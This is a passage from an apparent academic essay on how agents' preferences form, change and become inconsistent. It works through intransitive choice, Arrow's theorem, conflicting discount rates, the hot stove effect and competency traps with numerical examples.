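We could also move her to a factory where nobody steals. She would soon estimate *b* correctly and have no more surprises, so the rule for changing *w* would leave her weight at 1.95. She would keep producing about 24 although she could produce 25. This is the kind of evidence that Bowles asked for, a preference that shows up outside the situation that produced it. Cohen and Axelrod's equations therefore describe a change of goal. They don't show that a real manager would change her goal when a rule of thumb would have been enough.

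The rule of thumb may be less stable than a taste for the work. Once the manager who started at 10 has settled, she estimates *b* at 7.45. By her formula, cutting *x* from 4.70 to 3.72 would raise output from 12.9 to 13.9. If she wants only output, the rule seems to her to waste one unit per period, so she will be tempted to drop it. But her formula is wrong, and if she drops the rule, she will get 11.4 and start to slide back towards *x* = 3. A manager who values the work isn't tempted, because she thinks the work is worth the lost unit. Still, someone who wants only output could keep the rule simply because it has worked, as people do with recipes they don't understand.

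Psychologists have some evidence that people can come to value something for its own sake after first pursuing it as a means. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that theories of learning usually take goals as given, partly because experimenters tell participants what to aim for. They review findings that people tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded, and that artificial agents can store a value for an intermediate state that has often led to reward. They also note that an agent's goals determine which outcomes it finds rewarding, and that those rewards then teach it which goals to value. They suggest that this circularity could explain some habits and addictions. But someone with fixed goals would also return to tasks they are good at, so that finding doesn't show whether people have acquired a new goal or are following a rule of thumb.

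### Goals chosen for the surprise they offer

In the factory, surprise changes how much the manager values an activity, but she doesn't want surprise itself. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes an agent that chooses its goals by how much pleasant surprise it expects from them.

Gershman's agent sets its own reward, unlike the program that chose Mara's transport. It picks a state of the world as its goal, gives itself a reward of 1 for being there and 0 anywhere else, and learns how to get there. The value of a goal is the total reward the agent can expect from pursuing it, with later rewards counting for less. The agent chooses among goals using what Gershman calls a subjective function, so named because it depends on the agent's own state as well as the outside world.

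The agent can't simply choose the goal with the highest value, because it would then pick the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman suggests that it should choose by expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the future differences between the rewards it gets and the rewards it predicted. At each step, the error is the reward received, plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the present state. When we add up the errors along a path, each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is

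expected prediction error = true value − estimated value.

Suppose that reaching the exit of a maze is worth 0.8 to the agent, but the agent currently estimates its value at 0.3. The maze's score is the difference, 0.5. Once the agent has mastered the maze, its estimate is also 0.8 and the score is 0, so it looks for something else to do. A maze it knows it can't solve also scores 0. The agent is therefore drawn to goals that are currently neither too easy nor too hard for it.

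Gershman argues that an agent that writes its own rewards can't cheat simply by declaring everything rewarding, because its estimates would rise to match and bring the prediction error to zero. The agent could keep its estimates low by learning slowly, but then it would get less value. To make that loss count, Gershman combines value and expected prediction error in one score. He suggests that people may differ in how they weight the two, and so in how easily they deceive themselves.

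Some behaviour fits the proposal well. Gershman cites an experiment by Chu and Schulz with four- and five-year-olds in a room where some pencils hung within easy reach and others required a jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but children invited to make a game of it preferred to jump. They may have wanted the less predictable outcome, or they may simply have enjoyed jumping.

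The evidence on why agents seek or avoid information is harder to assess. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test, while pigeons will give up half their food for an option where a light signals early whether food is coming. Gershman argues that people avoid the test because their estimates are too optimistic, so the news would disappoint them, and that pigeons choose the light because their estimates are too pessimistic. There is independent evidence of the people's optimism, but the pigeons' pessimism is a hypothesis. Without a separate measurement of it, the theory can assume whatever estimate fits the choice, which is the freedom Stigler and Becker disliked in explanations by taste.

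Their dispute with Bowles also arises here in mathematical form. Gershman accepts that we could rewrite any agent of this kind as one with a single fixed reward function if we counted its internal state as part of its environment. Becker did much the same when he put stocks of past consumption into an unchanging utility function. Gershman prefers to keep two levels because an agent that has settled on a goal can solve a much smaller problem. But the agent may stick with a bad goal too long, as people often do.

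In the factory trap, such an agent would lose interest in staying at *x* = 3, because no surprises are left there. Moving to *x* = 5 would bring a pleasant surprise of 8, but the agent has to predict where the surprises are, and with the manager's formula it would predict none anywhere. To escape, it would need some other source of expectations or a habit of trying things at random. Gershman says the proposal is not yet a fully worked-out practical algorithm, and he leaves open how well it would work with very many possible goals.

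### Preferences as learned patterns

The manager's weight and Gershman's goals both belong to an agent that tries to maximize something. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. It models a person as if her brain contained something like a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. She acts by predicting what someone like her would do and then doing it.

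In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she predicts that Alice will eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably predict that Alice will eat the banana, and then eat it. She never compares two utilities, and her liking for apples is one more fact about Alice that affects the prediction.

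On this theory, a person can still list her options, work out the consequences of each and choose the one with the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues treat this as a procedure that people learn in communities that expect it, such as economics and engineering, where a manager who can't produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. More often, they think, a person asks what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does here. They cite a study by Harris and colleagues of Hadza bow makers, who make effective hunting bows but don't understand some of the design trade-offs. Most of the bow makers explained their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

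In this theory, experience changes preferences in two ways. A new memory can change a choice at once, as Bob's request does. Repeated experience gradually changes the predicting network itself, so that Alice no longer has to recall anything to act. Leibo and colleagues conclude that preferences are path dependent, because different early experiences can put a person on different but equally consistent paths. The two factory managers are a small example, although their weights came from surprises about output. Leibo and colleagues would expect a manager's values to depend more on what the people around her treat as good management than on such surprises. The values of Edgerton's farmers varied with the tribe they lived in, which fits that expectation better than it fits Cohen and Axelrod's rule.

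One could test the difference by comparing two managers who had the same record of outputs and surprises but whose colleagues had different ideas of the job. Under Cohen and Axelrod's rule, both managers would put the same weight on production work, but the theory of appropriateness predicts that their values would diverge.

Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory explains everything that utility theories explain and does so with fewer assumptions, because it needs only prediction and no utility function. This count of assumptions seems too generous, because a network trained on a whole culture contains far more adjustable numbers than Becker's utility functions and could produce almost any behaviour after suitable training. Becker and Murphy's model predicted a response to future cigarette taxes, which economists could then look for. The theory of appropriateness will need predictions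 that are as easy to test.

It does make conflict within one person easy to describe. Alice may be a parent, a colleague and a friend, and she has a different idea of what to do under each identity. The situation determines which identity guides her, so she might keep the apple for Bob at the office and give it to her daughter at home.

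## How do several objectives produce inconsistent choices?

Alice's choices vary with her surroundings, but a person with conflicting goals can also choose inconsistently while her surroundings stay the same. This can happen when she compares options two at a time, even if she uses a rule that seems sensible.

### Counting criteria

May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, x, y and z. He described the partners like this:

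| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students saw only two partners at a time and had to pick one. Suppose a student picks whoever is better on more criteria. She picks x over y for intelligence and wealth, y over z for intelligence and beauty, and z over x for beauty and wealth. Her choices form a cycle, even though the ranking on each criterion is transitive.

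Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27 per cent, chose in this cycle. If everyone had tossed a coin for each choice, we would expect about eight students in this cycle and about eight in the opposite one, but none of May's students chose in the opposite cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet had described the same cycle in majority voting in 1785, and May applied it to individuals by treating each of a person's criteria as a voter.

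May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory can't describe people's preferences even approximately. His experiment is limited support for such a broad claim. Most of the students did not cycle. Each student also made each choice only once, so we can't tell whether those who did cycle were counting criteria or had changed their minds between questions.

### Small differences that add up

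Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, asked people to make the same choices many times, with a particular rule in mind. He illustrated the rule with an employer who cares far more about intelligence than about experience. She knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so when two candidates differ by three points or less, she takes the more experienced one. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. She takes the first over the second and the second over the third, because in each pair she prefers the one with more experience. But she takes the third over the first, because the third's IQ is four points higher.

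Tversky designed five gambles to produce this pattern. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a chance of 7 in 24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but won slightly more often, down to gamble e, which paid $4.00 with a chance of 11 in 24. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for gamble a to $1.83 for gamble e. Students saw the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in chance easy to overlook.

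He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first choices suggested they were using the rule. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times. One student chose a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent of the time, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle like this in their majority choices. One student explained that he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart. He did not think this could make his choices intransitive, but he wasn't sure.

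In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. The 15 students Tversky had selected made cyclic choices in 31 per cent of the triples of applicants, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if their underlying majority preferences were transitive. When shown his cycles, one student said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule to him, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

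Tversky then asked which ways of comparing options can produce cycles. A person who scores each option separately, as with a utility function, and picks the higher score can't choose in a cycle. She may instead compare the options one criterion at a time, decide how much each difference matters, and add up the results. This is often easier, since she compares IQ with IQ and years with years.

To see the danger, suppose we give May's partners 2 points for best, 1 for middle and 0 for worst on each criterion. Each partner totals 3, so adding the points makes them equally good. Counting the criteria each partner wins treats every difference as the same size, and it puts x above y, y above z, and z above x. Now suppose large differences matter disproportionately, so we square each difference before adding or subtracting it. Then x gains 1 over y on intelligence and 1 on wealth but loses 4 on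 beauty, so y comes out ahead. Likewise, z beats y and x beats z, so the cycle runs the other way.

Tversky proved that, with three or more criteria, this kind of comparison is always transitive only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size. In that case, it ranks options the same way as scoring each one separately.

### Rankings that vary from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that Tversky's data don't establish cyclic preferences. In their example, three times a week a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. She does so because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Her three daily rankings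 have the same pattern as May's three criteria, but only one applies at a time, so she never has a cyclic preference.

This explanation has limits that we can test. Suppose someone picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. If she always has some transitive ranking in mind, both preferences must hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever they do she also prefers A to C. So she must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, writing *P*(A,B) for the proportion of times she picks A over B,

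*P*(A,B) + *P*(B,C) − *P*(A,C) ≤ 1.

Tversky's student took a over c 70 per cent of the time and c over e 60 per cent, so he should have taken a over e at least 30 per cent of the time, but he did so only 15 per cent of the time. However, he faced each pair just 20 times, and when Regenwetter and colleagues tested all his choices together, they found that chance could easily explain the shortfall. Only one of the eight students broke limits of this kind by more than chance allows, even though Tversky had selected them for being prone to cycles.

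They also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using updated payoffs and two further sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the limits significantly, and both came from the same person. Chance alone would produce two or three. The test was fairly sensitive, since it rejected the transitive explanation for 77 per cent of simulated data sets generated by other patterns of choice.

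This seems to me a good reply to the claim that people commonly have cyclic preferences at a single moment, but it doesn't rule out another kind of inconsistency. The adviser had a reason to rank the places differently each day, but a student who ranks the same gambles one way now and another way ten minutes later still has no stable ranking. If she has several objectives and thinks mostly about payoffs on one trial and about chances on the next, her choices will vary in this way.

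The reply also doesn't rule out cycles with other options. For example, suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each lottery's prizes equally likely. All three pay 5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five of nine, and C pays more than A in five of nine. Anyone who picks the lottery more likely to pay more in each pair will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after considering noisy transitive explanations.

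### Arrow's theorem within one agent

Is there a better rule than counting criteria? The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His proof applies equally well if the "voters" are one agent's criteria. There must be at least three options and a finite number of criteria, and the conditions become:

- The rule works whatever rankings the criteria give.
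- If one option is better than another on every criterion, the agent prefers it.
- Her preference between two options depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.
- Her overall preferences are complete and transitive.
- No single criterion always gets its way.

The proof is short for two criteria. Suppose Mara judges journeys by cost and speed, and the bicycle is cheaper than the bus but slower. Suppose also that she prefers the bicycle. By the third condition, she must then prefer it to the bus regardless of where the car ranks on cost or speed.

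Now suppose the options rank bicycle, bus, car by cost and bus, car, bicycle by speed. The bus beats the car on both, so she prefers the bus to the car. She also prefers the bicycle to the bus, so by transitivity she prefers the bicycle to the car. The car is faster than the bicycle, so her preference follows cost rather than speed for this pair too. Repeating the argument with the options relabelled shows that the same holds for every pair, which breaks the last condition. If we had instead assumed that she prefers the bus to the bicycle, her preferences would have followed speed for every pair. Assuming that she is indifferent between the two leads to a contradiction.

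Some of these conditions are easier for one person to give up than for an electorate. Mara may be content to choose by cost alone. Or the rankings she meets in practice may never cause a problem. For example, with three options and an odd number of criteria that allow no ties, counting can't produce a cycle if one of the options isn't the worst on any criterion. But she can't rely on that when new options keep turning up.

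The third condition is the most questionable because it excludes the size of each difference between two options. It also excludes information about other options, which seems right. If the bus saves Mara ten minutes but costs £2 more than the bicycle, Arrow's conditions let her use only the facts that it is faster and more expensive. If she values ten minutes at £3, she can put both differences on one scale and give each journey a total score, which guarantees a transitive ranking. Her preference between the bicycle and the bus still doesn't depend on the car.

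Such scores have to be cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful. They must also be comparable across criteria, because Mara can't weigh a difference of ten minutes against a difference of £2 without an exchange rate between them. Simon's agent didn't need an exchange rate because it had a separate minimum standard for each goal.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under two premises, an agent's overall score must be a weighted sum of the scores for its separate objectives, apart from a constant. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem. The first premise is that each objective and the agent's overall preferences satisfy the conditions for maximising an average score. The second is that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally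 good for every objective. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so designers of learning systems face the question of which to use. The weights must be the same in every situation, which causes trouble when the objectives differ in how much they discount the future.

### Two degrees of patience

A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose an agent has a patient objective with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a factor of 0.5. At each decision, she averages each reward's two discounted values with equal weight. She can choose a reward of 10 at some date or 13 one step later.

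| Steps until the 10 arrives | Value of the 10 | Value of the 13, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.55 |

Two steps before a reward of 10 arrives, an agent plans to pass it up and wait for a later reward of 13. One step before, she already prefers the 10, and she takes it when it arrives. She is time-inconsistent because her preference changed even though nothing unexpected happened.

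Neither objective would cause this reversal alone. The patient objective always favours the 13, which is worth 11.7 after a one-step wait, while the impatient objective always favours the 10, because the same wait reduces the 13 to 6.5. Their average switches from the 13 to the 10 because delay shrinks the impatient values faster. A reward two steps away keeps 0.81 of its value on the patient scale and 0.25 on the impatient scale, so the patient objective has about 76 per cent of the influence. It needs just over 67 per cent for the 13 to win, but at the moment of choice it has only 50 per cent. Each week, Ines may plan on Sunday mostly for her health, then give comfort its full weight when she decides on Monday.

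The reversal disappears if the agent lets the weights change over time instead of making them equal again at every decision. After two steps, she multiplies the patient weight by 0.9² and the impatient one by 0.5². The 10 is now available immediately, but it still scores 5.3 and the 13 still scores 5.55, so she carries out her plan to wait for the 13.

Pitis shows how costly the reversal can become when it repeats. An agent chooses at each step between work and play. Play gives 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two objectives gives these totals:

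| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proved that no fixed weights can avoid this problem in general. Suppose tomorrow's values of a plan under two objectives are *V*₁ and *V*₂, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Today, the agent values tomorrow's part of the plan at *w*₁γ₁*V*₁ + *w*₂γ₂*V*₂. Tomorrow, with the same weights, it will value that part at *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂. For the two valuations to rank all plans alike, today's must equal tomorrow's multiplied by some overall discount factor γ. That requires *w*₁γ₁ = *w*₁γ and *w*₂γ₂ = *w*₂γ. If neither weight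 is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must therefore be equal.

The equations also give a remedy, which is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is then worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.25 + 2.43, or 2.68, so the agent starts work. With this change, the reward for playing depends on the agent's history as well as its present state and action. Rewards that depend only on the present state and action are called Markovian, which is why the title of Pitis's paper uses the term "non-Markovian". To account for its history, the agent needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, the current weight.

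I hesitate to call this a full solution to the conflict. After ten steps, the weight on work is about 357 times the weight on play, so the agent's later choices serve almost only work. Someone also has to choose the starting point for the weights, and an agent that resets it every morning faces the original conflict again. Pitis accepts that this kind of consistency lets the weights at the first moment control later choices. He suggests gradually shifting the inherited weights towards fresh ones.

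In one of his examples, the agent slowly comes to value playing once every ten steps. With a moderate rate of fading, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays every ten steps. By the first day's standards, this sequence is worth 3.105, slightly less than the 3.2 from playing once and then working forever.

### Attending to goals in turn

An agent can also attend to its goals one at a time instead of combining them. Richard Cyert and James March observed in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms often handle conflicting goals this way. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers may do first one and then the other.

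Suppose a factory wants to deliver orders on time and keep its overtime bill within budget. In March, deliveries are late, so the manager approves overtime. In April, the overtime bill is over budget, so she bans overtime, and by May deliveries are late again. Judging only by her decisions, she preferred overtime to late deliveries in March and late deliveries to overtime in April. No single ranking of the two fits both months, but both decisions fit a simple rule of dealing with whichever target is being missed. Like the adviser with her three buildings, the manager ranks her options differently at different times, but in the manager's case each decision helps determine the next ranking.

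The manager never has to decide how many late orders are worth a thousand pounds of overtime. She also avoids the paralysis of trying to improve many things at once. Suppose any proposed change has an even chance of helping each goal, independently of the others. With two goals, one proposal in four helps both, but with ten, only about one in a thousand helps them all. A firm that required every change to help every goal would hardly ever change anything. If it looks at one goal at a time, it can adopt half the proposals it considers, although some will undo earlier gains.

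Research on how organisations learn from their results owes much to Cyert and March's model. In its simple version, a firm compares a result with a target, counts it as a success or a failure, and keeps or changes what it was doing. Audia and Greve (2021) extend the model in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* with a closer account of multiple goals. Levinthal and Rerup (2021) point out in *The Plural of Goal* that when results are good for one goal and bad for another, people have to interpret them before they can learn from them.

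Cohen and Axelrod's factory manager would have this difficulty if she cared about safety as well as output. Suppose she cuts production work, and both output and accidents fall by more than she expected. Under their rule, the larger fall in output should make her value production work more, but the larger fall in accidents should make her value it less. Whether she comes to value it more or less depends on which surprise she applies the rule to.

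Levinthal and Rerup discuss three ways people respond to mixed results. They may read the results in whatever way makes them look good, so that a manager whose output fell talks about accidents instead. They may fight over the interpretation, with the sales and accounts departments each pressing their own. Or they may accept the ambiguity and keep both readings in mind, which can help them learn or simply give them a richer understanding of what happened. In the first two cases, the firm may learn more from experience about who is persuasive than about which policy works.

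### Working back from choices to goals

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) ask how many objectives lie behind a person's choices when we can see only the choices. They suppose that we know what the person would pick from every possible menu. They then look for a set of rankings, called rationales, such that each choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one of them.

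Any set of choices can be explained with enough rankings, because we could give every menu its own. The interesting question is therefore how few rankings are enough. With *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings always are. To see why, suppose b is an option that the person doesn't choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, we write a ranking with that option first and b second. If she picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with her choice at the top explains it. If she picks b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with that option at the top explains her choice because b is the best of what is left.

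Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need the full *N* − 1 rankings. So we learn very little about a person if we need 19 rankings to explain her choices among 20 options, but if two rankings explain all of them, we have found real structure in her behaviour.

Two rankings can always explain choices among only three options, so May's cycle is a poor guide to what his students were thinking. Suppose a student picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and also picks x when she sees all three partners. The ranking x-y-z explains every choice except z over x, and any ranking with z at the top explains that one. We would infer two rankings, though she may have used three criteria and, in each pair, chosen the partner who was better on more of them.

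The smallest number of rankings that explains a person's choices can also overstate how many concerns the person has. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy, the method needs three rankings when there are eight slices and ten when there are 1,024. The obvious explanation involves two concerns, cake and manners, however many slices there are. A voter who always picks the middle candidate may simply be balancing left against right, but the method needs at least 41 rankings to account for her choices among 100 candidates.

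The opposite error is also possible, because a single ranking can explain all the choices of a person with two objectives. For example, she might pick the most generous option on the menu if it does more than a certain amount of good, and otherwise suit herself. Her ranking puts the options that do enough good at the top, in order of generosity, and the rest below, in order of her own convenience. Kalai and colleagues contrast her with someone who is generous unless it requires too great a sacrifice. How much he sacrifices by choosing the most generous option depends on what else is on the menu, so his choices typically need two rankings.

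Models that specify how a person uses her criteria can make firmer predictions. Economists have studied agents who apply two criteria in a fixed order, using the first to eliminate options and the second to choose among the rest. Suppose Tom first rules out cycling whenever the car is available, and otherwise ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above the car. When he compares two options at a time, his choices will form their usual cycle. When all three are available, he will take the bus. But no agent of this kind could choose cycling over the bus and cycling over the car, yet take the bus from all three, because cycling would survive the first step and then beat whatever else survived. An observer who saw that pattern could reject this model, though two unrestricted rankings would fit it. Even when the model fits, more than one pair of criteria can usually produce the same choices,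 so an observer would have to ask Tom why he rules out cycling, or watch what he does when the reason no longer applies.

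## How can experience lock in an inconsistency?

Tom has had ten years of journeys to learn from, and his choices still form a cycle. Experience can preserve an inconsistency like his as well as correct it, because an agent's choices determine much of what it experiences next.

Experience can also lock in a ranking that is arbitrary but consistent, as it did for Cohen and Axelrod's two factory managers. An early accident can lead to a consistent or an inconsistent ranking, depending on how the agent learns.

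### Three habits that never meet

Omar travels by bicycle, bus or car, but he never has all three to choose from. On Mondays his partner takes the car, so he chooses between the bicycle and the bus. On Wednesdays his daughter takes the bicycle, so he chooses between the bus and the car. On Fridays the bus doesn't run, so he chooses between the car and the bicycle. (This example is our own and doesn't come from the literature.)

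Suppose all three are equally good, and Omar forms a separate habit for each day of the week. For each day, every option has a count that starts at one and rises by one each time he picks it on that day. He picks an option with probability proportional to its count. On the first Monday he is equally likely to cycle or take the bus. If he cycles, the counts become two and one, so he cycles the next Monday with probability 2/3. The chance that he cycles on both Mondays is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that he takes the bus both times is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

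After any number of Mondays, every possible number of bicycle rides is equally likely. Each new Monday changes the proportion of rides less than the one before did, so the proportion settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Each of the three habits is therefore equally likely to lean either way, and they form independently, so there are eight equally likely patterns. Six of them fit a ranking. The other two are cycles, so Omar has a one in four chance of ending up with a cycle. In one, he usually picks the bicycle over the bus, the bus over the car, and the car over the bicycle. In the other, he usually makes the opposite choice in all three cases.

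Regenwetter and colleagues explained apparent cycles by supposing that people switch between transitive rankings. That explanation requires the three proportions (bicycle over bus, bus over car, car over bicycle) to add up to between 1 and 2. Omar's total is outside that range a third of the time, so the explanation often fails here.

The one-quarter figure doesn't depend on the exact rule. Omar would get the same result if he tossed a coin on the first Monday, Wednesday and Friday and stuck to the outcomes for ever. Cycles become much more likely with more options. If an agent forms an independent habit for every pair, its habits fit a single ranking about 38 per cent of the time with four options, 12 per cent with five, and one time in ten million with ten.

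Now suppose Omar keeps one count for each vehicle, whatever the day. If he usually picks the bicycle over the bus and the bus over the car, the bicycle must have a higher count than the bus, and the bus a higher count than the car. The bicycle's count is then higher than the car's, so he usually picks the bicycle on Fridays too. He may occasionally complete a cycle by chance, but his usual choices can't form one.

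If this Omar always takes the vehicle with the higher count, he ends up with one of six rankings, and which one depends on luck in the first few weeks. If he chooses in proportion to the counts instead, the ranking fades. Suppose the bicycle has 50 per cent of his total count, the bus 30 and the car 20. He then chooses the bicycle over the bus about 63 per cent of the time and over the car about 71 per cent of the time. Bicycle trips make up only 45 per cent of all his journeys, so the bicycle's lead shrinks.

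Whether experience locks in an inconsistency therefore depends on what the agent stores and whether it ever compares one context with another. An agent that stores a value for each option carries what it learns on Monday over to Friday, but one that stores a habit for each choice doesn't. The second agent's habits can contradict each other indefinitely unless something makes it consider them together. Omar might notice the contradiction if all three vehicles were available on the same morning, but they never are.

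The example leaves out how the journeys turn out. Suppose Omar enjoyed the bicycle most and the car least, so that a bicycle ride added three to its count, a bus ride two and a car journey one. In the long run, the better option would almost certainly win on each day, and his three habits would fit one ranking. So experience can remove a cycle if the options really differ and the agent keeps trying the ones it uses less, but often it stops trying them.

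### When a bad result is the last one

Suppose an option yields +3 or −1 at even odds, while doing nothing yields 0. The option is worth +1 on average, so a learner who knew the odds would take it every time. A learner who quits if her first try brings a loss has a 50% chance of abandoning it. If she does, she never finds out that she was wrong, because she gets no more results from it.

Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from the story of a cat that once jumped on a hot stove. In Fujikawa's retelling in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, the cat will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

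A more careful learner might average all her results and stop only when the average falls below 0. This hardly helps, because she still stops if her first try is a loss, and a few learners who start with a win stop later, after a long run of losses. About 54 per cent end up avoiding the option. The others keep going and learn that it is worth about +1.

The learners' estimates end up too low on average because only overestimates get corrected. A learner whose first outcome is +3 thinks too well of the option, tries it again, and reaches a realistic view, while one whose first outcome is −1 thinks too badly of it and stops trying it. The final opinions of all such learners average about −0.05 for an option worth +1, although each learner has simply averaged the outcomes she saw.

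Denrell and March showed that learning can make someone avoid risk and resist anything new, even if they have no dislike of risk. People and organisations often seem to behave this way, and observers usually attribute it to their character. Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when the learner adapts more slowly or less precisely. In our example, a learner who always tries the option twice before judging it then rejects it a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth of the time if she always tries it four times.

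The bias can arise even if learners only take fewer samples of what they think is worse, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers such learners, as when a firm hires fewer graduates from a university that has disappointed it. In one of his examples, the true average is 0 and the results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. On average, the additional samples shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, but shrink a first average of −1 only to −2/3. The mean of the learners' final averages is −0.14, and almost 59 per cent of learners end up below 0.

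This bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling. Denrell also shows that learners who use Bayes' rule are right on average, but that most of them still end up too pessimistic, offset by a minority whose estimates are well above the average. The asymmetry remains even when the learner experiments skilfully. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) examines a decision maker who optimally balances the value of new information against what she gives up to get it, and proves that she can switch from experimenting to caution only after a bad outcome. She will sometimes give up a good option, but she would do worse on average with a rule that never did so.

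A learner who avoids a good option is mistaken, but she still has a consistent ranking. The hot stove effect can produce an inconsistency when she learns about the same options separately in different contexts. Suppose that after one bad journey, Omar stops using that vehicle on that day of the week. The bus breaks down on a Monday, the car gets stuck in traffic on a Wednesday, and the bicycle has a puncture on a Friday. He now chooses the bicycle over the bus on Mondays, the bus over the car on Wednesdays, and the car over the bicycle on Fridays, which is a cycle. He will never make the journeys that would show him he just had bad luck. If he had pooled his experience across days, he would have had one bad journey with each vehicle and no reason to rank any of them above the others.

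### Getting better at the wrong thing

Early choices can also persist because many options get better with practice, unlike the fixed options discussed so far. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations that are learning which procedures to use while also learning to use each one well. An organisation that gets good results from an inferior procedure uses it more and becomes better at it. It never practises the superior procedure enough to make it worth using. Levitt and March call this a competency trap.

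Research on aircraft production from the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the factory built more of them. The cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly the cost of the first multiplied by *n*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is a constant. Suppose that cost falls by 20 per cent each time the number built doubles, and that the first unit made by an old method costs 100. After six doublings, the 64th unit costs about 26. A new method would be 40 per cent cheaper at the same level of experience, so its first unit would cost 60. Its units would not become cheaper than the factory's current ones until the 14th. A manager who tried the new method for three or four units and compared costs would go back to the old one.

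If the new method's first unit cost 25, it would be chosen at once. Levitt and March similarly expect a new procedure to replace the status quo when its potential is much greater. They add that an organisation is more likely to get trapped if it is quick to drop a procedure after comparing results, and less likely if it is quick to master a new one. Their examples of society-wide traps are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

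Denrell and Le Mens (2020), in *Revisiting the competency trap*, found that even a learner who looks ahead and explores as much as she should comes to prefer options that start well and get worse over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve. In an article for general readers, Denrell argues that only an irrational belief in persistence would keep a firm out of the trap, and that this belief would do the firm more harm than good. That conclusion applies to a firm that can't tell in advance which options will improve. The manager in our example could escape the trap if she knew the cost curve for the new method.

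Like skill, information can build up with experience. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) studies a decision maker who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance gives her more precise information about later ones, and each rejection returns her information to its initial precision. Two lenders with the same aims could therefore treat the same applicant differently if they lent to different people last year.

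An agent in a competency trap usually ranks its options consistently, and even correctly given its current skills. But a trap can also preserve an inconsistency, as Ines's lack of cycling practice does.

Thinking takes effort too, and people may save it for unfamiliar situations. *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* (Ilut and Valchev, 2022) models a person who sees her situation perfectly but doesn't know the best thing to do. She can put effort into working out the answer or rely on conclusions she reached in similar situations. The more often she has thought about similar situations, the more confident she is in her first idea, and the less she thinks. Her actions also affect which situations she meets next. Suppose she believes she should spend freely when she has little money. She then stays poor, every month looks familiar, and she never reconsiders, even though she started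 with no bias in her beliefs or in how she updated them.

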